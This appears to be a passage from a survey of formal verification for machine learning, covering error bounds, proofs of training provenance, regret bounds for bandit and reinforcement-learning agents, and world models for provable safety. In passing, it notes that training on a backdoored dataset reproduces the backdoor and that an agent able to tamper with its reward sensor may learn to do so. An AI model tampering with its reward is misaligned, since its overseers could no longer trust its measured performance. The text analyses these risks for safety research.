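Correct updates don't guarantee a good model. Convergence theorems address this, and researchers have begun using AI to formalise them. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates published convergence proofs into Lean. For *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help formalise a new result about smooth convex functions. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill leads towards the lowest point. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so this theorem doesn't determine how low training will bring that loss.

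### Bounding the error of the trained model

A bound on the finished model's error doesn't depend on how well training went. The simplest one uses held-out examples, which played no part in training. Let p be the model's true error rate and p̂ its error rate on n held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives:

P(p > p̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin to add to the observed error:

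ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With n = 10,000 and δ = one in a million, ε = √(13.8/20,000) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. If a pedestrian detector fails on 3% of the held-out images, its true error rate is below 5.6%, unless the sample was a one-in-a-million fluke. Reducing δ to one in a trillion raises the margin only to 3.7 points, but halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size, so the bound is as easy to apply to a language model as to an ACAS Xu network.

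Very low failure rates are much harder to establish. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below one in a billion, this probability must be at most 5% when p is one in a billion, so:

n ≥ ln(20)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion

That means three billion trials without a single failure. At one trial a second, they would take 95 years.

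The margin also grows if developers use the held-out examples to choose between models, because any candidate might score well by luck. With 1,000 candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ), and the margin rises from 2.6 points to 3.2. Training on the examples amounts to choosing among every possible setting of the weights. A small network with 8,000 weights of two bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings. If its developers measure its error on the 10,000 examples it learned from, the margin is 75 points, which makes the bound almost useless. With 100,000 examples, the margin is still 24 points.

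Researchers have checked several results of this kind by machine. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) describes a system that Bagnall and Stewart built in the theorem prover Coq in 2019 to prove such bounds for trained models. It covers only models with a finite set of possible weights. Any network stored on a computer meets this condition, but counting the possible weights gives loose bounds.

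In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), Tassarotti and colleagues verified a guarantee for one learner. Each example is a number, labelled "yes" up to an unknown threshold t and "no" above it. The learner's guess for t is the largest number it has seen labelled "yes", so it can be wrong only about numbers between its guess and t. If a new example has probability ε of falling in a certain stretch just below t, then one training example in that stretch is enough to keep the error rate at or below ε. All n training examples miss the stretch with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so with 1,375 examples, the chance of an error rate above 1% is less than one in a million. The formal proof must also handle the case where one number is so common that no stretch has probability exactly ε.

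Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, removed the restriction to finitely many models. They measure a class of models by its Rademacher complexity R, which is how well the class can match random signs, on average. If no score exceeds b in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies:

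|average score on the sample − true average score| ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

For linear models with limited weights, R shrinks as the sample grows. But if a network is large enough to memorise any labels, R stays so high that the bound permits any error rate.

One way to get a tighter bound on a model's error is to analyse the training procedure itself. If replacing one training example can barely change the model, then the model can't have memorised much about that example. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses formal methods to prove limits on this change and derives error bounds from them. These error bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods. The largest cases are classifiers trained on top of existing language models, which is still far from training a whole language model.

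### What the bound assumes

The held-out theorem has the following form, where D is a probability distribution over examples:

for every D and every model h: if S is n independent draws from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ, error of h on D ≤ error of h on S + ε

The guarantee holds for every data distribution D, so nobody has to know what D is. But D must stay fixed, the training examples must be independent random draws from it, and the data the model receives in use must also come from D. Sonoda and colleagues build the first two conditions into the definition of a sample in their Lean code.

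No refinement step can remove these assumptions, because refinement compares two descriptions of a system that engineers build, and they don't build the traffic that a car will meet. The seL4 team could avoid such assumptions because their theorem holds whatever user programs do. But if the environment may do anything here, the detector could receive only images that it gets wrong, and the bound would be false.

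Engineers can make the assumptions true in one narrow case, when they pick test images at random from a fixed archive. The bound then holds for the archive, but the car has to handle images from the street. More data can show that the street has changed, but it can't prove that the street will stay the same. An agent's own actions may also change D, which is one reason to use the regret bounds of reinforcement learning instead.

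The bound also concerns average error. If people in wheelchairs appear in one image in a thousand, missing all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to a detector's error rate. An attacker can search for such cases and use only those. A proof about one fixed network does cover the worst case within a region of inputs, but only for properties that someone can write down.

### Refining a specification that contains chance

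A bound on error is a probabilistic specification, and ordinary refinement can fail to preserve one. Suppose a program should flip a fair coin. If its specification lists the allowed outputs as {heads, tails}, then a program that always prints heads is a correct refinement, because:

{heads} ⊆ {heads, tails}

The probability of heads has gone from 1/2 to 1, but the proof still holds. Confidentiality failed in a similar way for seL4 because, like probability, it depends on more than one run.

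Probabilistic refinement compares distributions of outcomes instead of single runs. The specification is a set of allowed distributions, and every distribution the code can produce must belong to it. For the fair coin, the set contains only the distribution in which heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so the program that always prints heads fails. If the specification allows only distributions in which the probability of a wrong answer is at most 5%, every refinement stays within that limit.

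Specifications often mix chance with choices left to the programmer, and then the order matters:

    Program 1:   g = heads or tails, as the programmer likes
                 c = flip a fair coin

    Program 2:   c = flip a fair coin
                 g = heads or tails, as the programmer likes

In program 1, g matches c with probability 1/2, whatever the programmer does. In program 2 the code can look at c first, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Probabilistic refinement deals with this by using the worst case. For every score f that depends on the outcome, it requires:

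lowest average of f that A allows ≤ lowest average of f that C allows

Here A is the specification and C is the code. Let f be 1 when g matches c and 0 otherwise. Program 1 guarantees an average f of 1/2 and program 2 guarantees 0, so program 2 does not refine program 1.

Certigrad connects a probabilistic specification to running code. It interprets each random program both as a formula for the average of any score and as a procedure that draws samples. Both interpretations follow the program's structure, so a theorem about averages also applies to the samples, provided that the basic random generators match their formulas. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic program, so this condition remains in the trusted base.

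The held-out bound also requires a particular order, in which developers fix the model before they draw the test examples. If they see the examples first, they can build a model that has memorised them, and its observed error will be zero whatever its true error is.

### Proving where the weights came from

Cryptography can enforce that order and show how training produced the weights. A developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. For each training step, the developer then proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the next batch of data. If the proof is zero-knowledge, an outsider can check it without seeing the data or the weights.

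Checking the proof must be much faster than repeating the training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main tool for this, the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding up its terms. For example, let g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

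1. The prover sends a formula for the sum over y alone: s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2 + 7x. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, such as 5. Since s(5) = 37, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends t(y) = g(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 37 and picks a random y, such as 4.
4. The checker calculates g(5, 4) = 71 directly and confirms that t(4) = 71.

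A prover who lies about the total has to send a false formula at some step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so checking the formula at a random number almost always exposes the lie when there are many numbers to pick from. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and most of a network's computation is matrix products.

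Producing the proof is still slow, because the prover must account for every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Xia and colleagues report proving times for a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation and changes only a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on one graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours to prove. At the same ratio, proving a two-month training run would take about 160 years on the same hardware. For a small network with 10 million parameters, *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update in less than a second.

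Repeating the training takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it works as a check only if the repetition gives exactly the same numbers. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, presents a language model whose every training step anyone can reproduce bit for bit on different hardware. Many auditors each check some of the steps, since one machine can't repeat the whole run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that slowed training by about 9–13%. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, replay requires access to the weights and data. It also has to be thorough, because auditors who replay a random 10% of the steps will miss a single tampered step nine times out of ten.

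A claim of provenance can also be true without showing that the weights were learned from the data, because a "training procedure" could contain the finished weights and print them out. *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore limits the length of the procedure's code, so that the information in the weights has to come from the data. The data may still be harmful. A proof of training connects weights to a dataset much as the seL4 team connected a binary to its C code, but a dataset with a planted backdoor does not specify good behaviour, and correct training will reproduce the backdoor.

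Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so their method proves the trained model's test scores instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves the committed model's scores on them. For one 512-token sequence, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

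If the auditor draws the sequences at random and scores each as pass or fail, the held-out bound applies, because the developer could not have fitted the model to them. At the reported speed, 10,000 sequences would take 15 days for the largest model, and three billion would take thousands of years even for the smallest. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so the deployed model needs either the same rounding or a separate argument that the two agree.

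## Can a theorem about an ideal learner be the top of the chain?

Learning theorists have guarantees for agents whose actions affect the data they see next. These guarantees compare the reward an agent earns with the reward it could have earned. In principle, one of them could be the abstract specification of a verified stack. The chain would run from a theorem about an ideal agent to an algorithm that keeps the guarantee and runs in reasonable time, then to code that implements the algorithm, and finally to the running system.

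A theorem about an ideal learner is attractive as a specification because it describes how well the agent learns, so nobody has to write down the right action for every situation. It is usually a regret bound, which limits how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy in a given class.

### A chain for a two-armed bandit

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of several arms. Each arm pays a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed average that the player doesn't know. If μ* is the highest of these averages, then:

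regret after n plays = n·μ* − expected total of the averages of the arms chosen

With two arms whose averages differ by 0.1, each wrong choice adds 0.1 to the regret. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed an algorithm called UCB1:

    play each arm once
    then, after t plays, choose the arm with the highest value of
        average reward so far + √(2 ln t / number of times played)

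The second term is a bonus that is larger for arms the algorithm has tried less often. Suppose that after 100 plays, arm A has an average reward of 0.50 from 40 plays and arm B has 0.55 from 60. With the bonus, A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.94, so UCB1 plays A.

For two arms with a gap of Δ between their averages, Auer and colleagues proved:

regret after n plays ≤ 8 ln(n)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

With Δ = 0.1, this gives:

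| Plays | Bound on regret | Cost of always choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 553 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 100,000 |

The bound is useless for about the first 7,100 plays, because it exceeds the regret from always choosing wrongly. After that, it quickly becomes informative. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per play tends to zero, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that UCB has this property even when the gap is unknown.

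The proof is short. If UCB1 chooses the worse arm, at least one of these must hold:

- the better arm's average so far is too low by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's average so far is too high by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's bonus is more than half the gap.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the first two are so rare that they account for fewer than four wrong choices on average, however long the game lasts. The third becomes impossible once the algorithm has played the worse arm 8 ln(n)/Δ² times, which is 7,369 times for n = 10,000. The expected number of wrong choices is therefore at most about 7,373. Each loses 0.1 on average, so the expected total loss is at most about 737.

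*Bandit algorithms in Lean* (Degenne and Rauber) proves a bound of this kind for a close variant of UCB1, and *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies one in Isabelle. Even a short theorem like this needs careful reading. The statement in Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* divides by every arm's gap, including the gap of zero between the best arm and itself. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so that term vanishes as it should, but readers can only tell this if they know the convention.

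Lean marks this algorithm "noncomputable" because its definition uses exact real numbers, which means Lean can't turn it into a program. Lean Machine Learning's *Practical Algorithms* proposes generating a floating-point version automatically, but the theorem wouldn't directly apply to that version. Another proposal is to prove the bound for an algorithm in which every operation may be slightly wrong. For UCB1, this should raise the bound very little. If each arm's score is off by at most ε, the argument above still works with Δ − 2ε in place of Δ in the third case. With ε equal to one millionth, the bound at 10,000 plays rises by about 0.03. Someone would still have to prove that the code's errors stay that small.

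A finished chain would establish that the running program's expected regret stays within the bound, provided the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each arm's average reward never changes. With a gap of 0.1 between two arms' averages, the program might choose the worse arm in nearly three quarters of the first 10,000 plays, but in only about 1% of the first million. These figures are averages over possible runs, so a single run could be worse. The device that measures the rewards would belong to the trusted base.

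In *Verified Learning Without Regret*, Merten, Bagnall and Stewart (2018) built most of such a chain for a different algorithm, multiplicative weights. It gives every action a weight, chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight, and reduces the weights of actions that incur losses. Unlike UCB1, it needs to learn after each round what loss every action would have incurred, but its guarantee doesn't require fixed averages and holds even if the environment adapts to the agent. Merten and colleagues proved the regret bound in Coq, proved that their implementation matches a specification, and generated OCaml code from the implementation. The OCaml code that sends and receives messages is unverified.

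They then used the regret bound to prove that when several agents divide network traffic among servers and each runs the algorithm, the total delay approaches a level at most 2.5 times the minimum, as long as each server's delay grows linearly with its load. The regret bound is therefore a two-sided specification, because the code below it in the chain satisfies it and the theorem about the whole network relies on it.

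### From planning to learning

A bandit's arms pay the same on average whatever the player did before. In most tasks an action also changes the situation. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best achievable value V of each state satisfies Bellman's equation:

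V(s) = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward + γV(next state))

Value iteration starts from any guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the correct values. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues proved this in Coq in *CertRL* (2020), along with a similar result for policy iteration. They wanted to close a gap in earlier work, which had verified safety constraints around a learning agent but left the learning algorithm in the trusted base.

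In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz extended the chain down to code. They started from a mathematical definition of expected reward in Isabelle, proved several algorithms correct against it, and replaced the mathematical sets and functions step by step with arrays and search trees. Isabelle then generated a program in Standard ML. The work took about 13,000 lines and filled a gap in a textbook proof.

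To keep the guarantee, their program stores numbers as exact fractions, which grow longer with every pass. Exact value iteration solved only 24 of 47 benchmark problems within the time and memory limits. Their remedy was to let a fast, unverified solver find the values and then run one verified pass. This works because, for any guess V:

largest error in V ≤ (largest change made by one more pass)/(1 − γ)

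If γ = 0.95 and one more pass changes no value by more than 0.001, every value is within 0.02 of the best possible. This method solved up to 40 of the 47 problems.

These algorithms plan rather than learn, because someone has to supply all the probabilities. Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, does without them. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves the estimate towards what just happened:

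Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(reward + γ·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and α is a step size that shrinks over time. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. Checking the argument by machine was useful because several published convergence proofs in the field had turned out to contain serious errors.

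Zhang's theorem makes a weaker top-level specification than the theorem for UCB1. It doesn't bound how long convergence takes, so the estimates could still be far off after any given number of steps. It also assumes the agent explores by a fixed rule throughout, so the agent's behaviour doesn't improve while it learns. Zhang expects convergence rates to be straightforward to add but says that allowing the rule to change would require major changes to the framework.

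### Where the chain breaks for stronger agents

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known definition of an ideal general agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It discards the programs that conflict with its observations, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. No computer can do this, because it would require knowing which programs ever produce an output, so AIXI can't be the specification of any code in the usual sense. A computable variant considers only programs up to a certain length l and running time t, but it needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose each action, and 2^l is more than 10³⁰ when l is 100 bits.

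Many bandits and small decision processes do have practical algorithms. The usual problem is that their theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner can represent. For UCB1, the arms' average rewards stay fixed in every hypothesis. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.6 for a million plays and then gives nothing, while arm B always gives 0.5. The old rewards keep A's average high, so UCB1 chooses A for more than 90,000 of the next 100,000 plays and loses over 45,000 in reward. The theorem limits total regret to about 1,100 when the averages are fixed, so it is still true but doesn't apply after A changes.

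A richer set of hypotheses helps, but an agent that runs on one computer can't represent in full detail a world that contains that computer and much else. Even AIXI has this problem, because a world that contains another AIXI is uncomputable and so isn't among its hypotheses.

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, described it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis H is a set of such probability distributions, and it makes no claim about which of them will apply. The agent judges a policy by its worst case:

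value of H = the highest, over all policies, of the lowest average reward that H allows

For example, suppose hypothesis H allows arm A to pay anything from 0 to 0.6 on each play, possibly depending on the past, while B pays 0.5 on average. A's worst case is 0, so always playing B gives the best guarantee, an average of 0.5 per play. An infra-Bayesian regret bound limits how far the learner falls short of this guarantee. The machine whose arm A stops paying after a million plays fits H, so the bound applies even though no hypothesis specifies when the payments stop. However, the bound compares the learner only with 0.5 per play, even during the million plays when A paid 0.6.

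*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives a general theory of such bounds. At each step, an adversary called nature may choose any distribution in the set, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The realizability assumption is therefore much weaker, since the true environment only has to fit inside one of the sets. The seL4 proof similarly allows user programs to do anything within their reach. The set must still exclude something, because a hypothesis that allows every outcome guarantees no reward.

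The theory covers small, simple settings so far. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) develops a counterpart of UCB and gives upper and lower bounds on its regret. The 2025 paper improves on the known bounds for one class of bandits and for decision processes small enough to store in a table, but its general bounds are not tight. A chain would also need an efficient algorithm, and researchers are still studying when one exists (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, 2026).

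Irreversible mistakes are a separate problem, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, moving left on the first turn leads to heaven, where every later turn is as good as possible, and moving right leads to hell, where every later turn is as bad as possible. In the other, the directions are reversed. If the agent moves left with probability p, then over n turns its regret is about (1 − p)n in one environment and pn in the other. One of these is at least n/2, so no policy has low regret in both.

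Learning theorists usually rule out such traps by assumption. UCB1's theorem assumes that each action's average reward stays fixed, so no choice can spoil later plays. Zhang's theorem assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can always recover from a mistake. Neither assumption holds for an agent that might delete the only copy of a file or injure someone. A designer who already knows which actions are irreversible can forbid them before learning starts, but then the safety comes from the designer's knowledge, not the regret bound.

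Current agents mostly come from deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and has no comparable theorem to refine. Zhang's proof relies on the updates bringing the estimates closer to the correct values on average. Changing one estimate in a table leaves the others alone, but changing a network's weights also alters its estimates for other states, possibly for the worse. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* schedules deep Q-learning for the project's third year, but formalising the algorithm won't supply the missing convergence guarantee.

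Another approach is to keep a trained model's weights fixed and prove a bound for the agent built around it. In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that write reusable instructions for themselves from feedback. The paper compares the agent with other complete procedures, each judged on the history that its own actions would have produced. This is a better comparison than the one for multiplicative weights, which takes the losses that actually occurred as given. If an agent cheats a trading partner on the first day and the partner never cooperates again, honesty looks worthless on every later day. The harm from cheating shows up only when the agent is compared with one that was honest from the start.

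Li and colleagues checked all thirteen of their numbered results in Lean. In outline, the main theorem says:

regret of the real agent ≤ regret of an ideal learner + losses where the two differ

The theorem takes bounds on those losses as inputs. Li and colleagues derive the bounds for one concrete example, but someone would have to establish them separately for a deployed language model. If the model falls short of the ideal learner by 0.01 per task on average, the theorem's bound on average regret can't fall below 0.01, however long the agent runs. The formal proof shows that the losses add up correctly, but it assumes the hard step from the ideal learner to a real network.

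### Is low regret a safety specification?

Regret measures loss against a reward that someone has chosen, so low regret means safe behaviour only if the reward already reflects what safety requires. In *CertRL*'s test environment, for example, a turtle moves around a grid, earning 1 point for a star and losing 10 for a red square. Each move has a 25% chance of going in the opposite direction. One of the stars has red squares above it and to its right, so any move away from it has at least a 25% chance of ending on red. The average loss from that risk is at least 2.5 points, so the star isn't worth taking if later points count almost as much as present ones. If the star were worth 10 points, the best policy would take it despite the danger, and Vajjha and colleagues' theorem would still hold.

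Increasing the penalty for an accident doesn't make a regret bound guarantee that the accident never happens. Suppose one arm of a bandit causes an accident with a reward of -99, while the other arms give rewards between 0 and 1. UCB1 needs all rewards to be between 0 and 1, so the designer has to shift the rewards and divide them by 100. The accident arm's gap is then close to 1, the largest possible, but the bound still allows nearly 80 accidents in 10,000 plays. UCB1 will cause at least one, because it starts by trying every arm. The scaling also shrinks a gap of 0.1 between two ordinary arms to 0.001, so the bound is uninformative about them until about 150 million plays, compared with 7,100 before.

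A better algorithm could reduce the number of accidents, but it would still have to experiment. As Auer and colleagues recount, Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret in the bandit problem must grow at least logarithmically under mild conditions. An agent that has to find out which arm is worse must keep trying that arm now and then. A runtime guard can prevent these trials by blocking the dangerous arm from the start, but it needs a specification of what is dangerous.

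A wrong reward can also make a good learner more dangerous than a bad one. If the agent can tamper with the device that reports its reward, and the model of the environment includes that option, tampering may be the policy with the highest reward. A proof of low regret would then show that the agent will learn to tamper.

For some systems, the reward is close to what people want. In the server network, users care about delay, which the verified algorithm minimises. But this guarantee covers only performance, and the owner would need separate proofs that, for example, no customer's data reaches another customer. For an agent with a broader task, someone first has to find a reward worth maximising. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) treats finding one as part of the problem and describes a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which would have an AI learn its user's values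 and act on them. She presents the protocol as a hypothesis, so it can't yet serve as the top of a chain.

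## Can the environment be modelled well enough for a proof to rest on it?

Even with a suitable reward or safety rule, a proof about an agent's effects needs a model of the world in which those effects occur. The seL4 team also needed a model, but theirs was unusually easy to get because a kernel acts on a processor, which is designed to behave as its manual describes. The programs running on the kernel are unpredictable, but the processor's memory protection limits what they can do.

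An agent that drives a car acts among people, weather and other machines. No manual specifies how they will all behave, and no chip keeps them within limits. Even a processor can depart from its manual, as the seL4 team's faulty board did. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### A scale of world models

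Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A trained generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
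| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 0 has no model of the environment because nobody has stated the assumptions, while level 5 has none because the property needs no assumptions. A limit on what a program outputs can reach level 5, but "the car hits nobody" can't, because the brakes don't work in some possible worlds.

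The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a proof. Experts can audit a level 3 model and still miss something, whereas a level 4 model comes with a proof that it covers everything the laws of physics allow. The main obstacle to building one is the amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, the way scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. A system can also combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of society, but a proof that uses both is only as reliable as the weaker models.

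### Imprecise but sound

The condition for a sound model resembles the simulation argument for seL4, with the world in place of the code. Let abs(x) be the model's description of a real state x. The model is a sound over-approximation if, for all real states x and x′:

if x can become x′, then the model allows abs(x) to become abs(x′)

The 2024 paper's version also covers probabilities and allows several descriptions of the same real state. A theorem prover can check such a condition for code, because code is text with a defined meaning. When the condition is about the world, it is a hypothesis that observations can refute, but no proof can establish it below level 4.

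A bouncing ball shows how making a model less precise can make it sound. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses one to introduce differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic for systems that combine separate steps with continuous motion. In dL, a system is a program that can contain differential equations and free choices. In outline, the ball is:

    repeat any number of times:
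        move under gravity for any length of time, never below the ground
        if height = 0:  velocity = −c × velocity

The number c is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps when it bounces. A safety theorem in dL has the form P → [program] Q, which means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every possible run. Platzer proves that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H, and sets c = 1 to keep the proof short. The proof uses an invariant, where x is the height, v the velocity and g the strength of gravity:

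v² = 2g(H − x)

Since v² is never negative, x can't exceed H. But this precise model is wrong about every real ball, because real balls lose speed when they bounce. Suppose instead that c can be anything from 0 to 1, and can differ from one bounce to the next. The invariant becomes:

v² ≤ 2g(H − x)

This still implies that x never exceeds H. The new model can't predict how high the ball will bounce, but it covers the real losses. Air resistance would require a similar change to the equation for the fall.

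### What a loose model costs

A model that allows everything is sound, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. Robots that move among people show where the losses start. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, let an obstacle move in any way at all, up to a top speed V. Their robot travels at speed v, can brake at a rate b and accelerate at a rate A, and makes a new decision at least every τ seconds. They prove that it is safe to keep driving if the distance to the nearest obstacle is more than:

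v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aτ²/2 + τ(v + V))

Here v²/(2b) is the robot's braking distance, and Vv/b is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The rest allows for what both can do before the robot's next decision. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with b = 2, A = 1 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Obstacles never move | 1.3 m |
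| People move at up to 2 m/s | 3.6 m |
| People move at up to 2 m/s, and the brakes may lose half their force | 6.8 m |
| People move at up to 8 m/s | 10.5 m |

A robot that has to allow for people running can't drive at this speed down a busy hospital corridor. Even at 0.5 metres per second, it still needs 3.3 metres.

The loose model also limits which properties are true. A person in it may walk into a robot that has stopped, so no controller can rule out every collision. Mitsch and colleagues instead prove that no collision happens while the robot is moving. A robot can satisfy this property by stopping right in front of someone, or by never moving at all. Proving that the robot also leaves people enough room to avoid it requires assumptions about how quickly they react and how hard they can brake. Proving that it reaches its destination takes further assumptions, since an obstacle that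 can go anywhere can block every route.

Nondeterminism can therefore usefully bound human behaviour when the danger depends on something with a physical limit, such as how fast people can run, but not when it depends on what someone decides to do. If an agent gives advice, a sound model has to include every way a person might respond, and for almost any advice some of those responses are harmful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes an exception where the law of large numbers smooths out individual choices, as it may for demand on an electrical grid. But that law works best when people act more or less independently, and millions of them turn on their air conditioning at once during a heatwave.

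### How quickly small errors add up

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues requires a very small ε when an agent acts often. A driving program that acts every 0.03 seconds takes 10,000 steps in five minutes, so even with ε = 0.0001 a proof supports only about 37% confidence over that time. For 99% confidence, ε would have to be about one in a million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million steps without an error, or 25 hours of driving. The test has to last about 300 times as long as the period it covers, so 1,000 hours of driving would require 300,000 hours of testing.

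The formula requires that ε limit the chance of an error at each step, given that none has happened yet. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, the result can be much worse. Suppose the model is certain to make one error in 10,000 steps, and it is equally likely to come at any step. The chance of an error at any particular step is only 0.0001, but the chance of completing all 10,000 without one is zero. Errors weaken the guarantee less when they occur together. If ice makes the model wrong throughout one trip in 10,000, and it is right on all the others, then 99.99% of trips are free of errors. The system may also stay safe while the model is wrong, so these figures are lower limits on the chance that it stays safe.

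The value of ε also depends on what the agent does. An agent that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to find plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. An error rate measured while people were driving may therefore be too low when the agent drives.

### Which of Dickson's objections survive?

Dickson uses the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, to show how little a proof covers. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but their guarantee covered only the program's internal design, not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. He cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He concludes that no one will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world.

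Ammann accepts that a guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model only has to be accurate, not exact. The robot proofs support her, because they cover physical motion without predicting it. But the lander example still counts against her view. Modellers can easily allow for an imprecise number by widening its range, but that doesn't help with something they left out. A model that sets limits on wind and thrust doesn't cover a short circuit unless someone thought to include one.

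One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, and the team found that adding three springs to the simulation was good enough. This is evidence that a simple model can be useful, but, as Ammann says, the model has no certified limit on its error, so a proof of safety couldn't rest on it.

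Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, he thinks one would have to simulate a whole human body at the level of molecules. In 2022 the leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answers that showing a virus can't enter human cells is enough to show that it can't infect people. One would model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and check that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

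This reply removes most of the complexity only by narrowing the question. A bacterium with an added toxin gene can poison someone without entering their cells, and a virus that passes the test might mutate later. The model of each pair must also never miss a real interaction. Ammann accepts that her wider plan, which would use such tests to screen DNA and prepare antibodies, is beyond current capabilities.

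Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs good predictions only along the path it follows, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. An AI can also do damage it did not predict.

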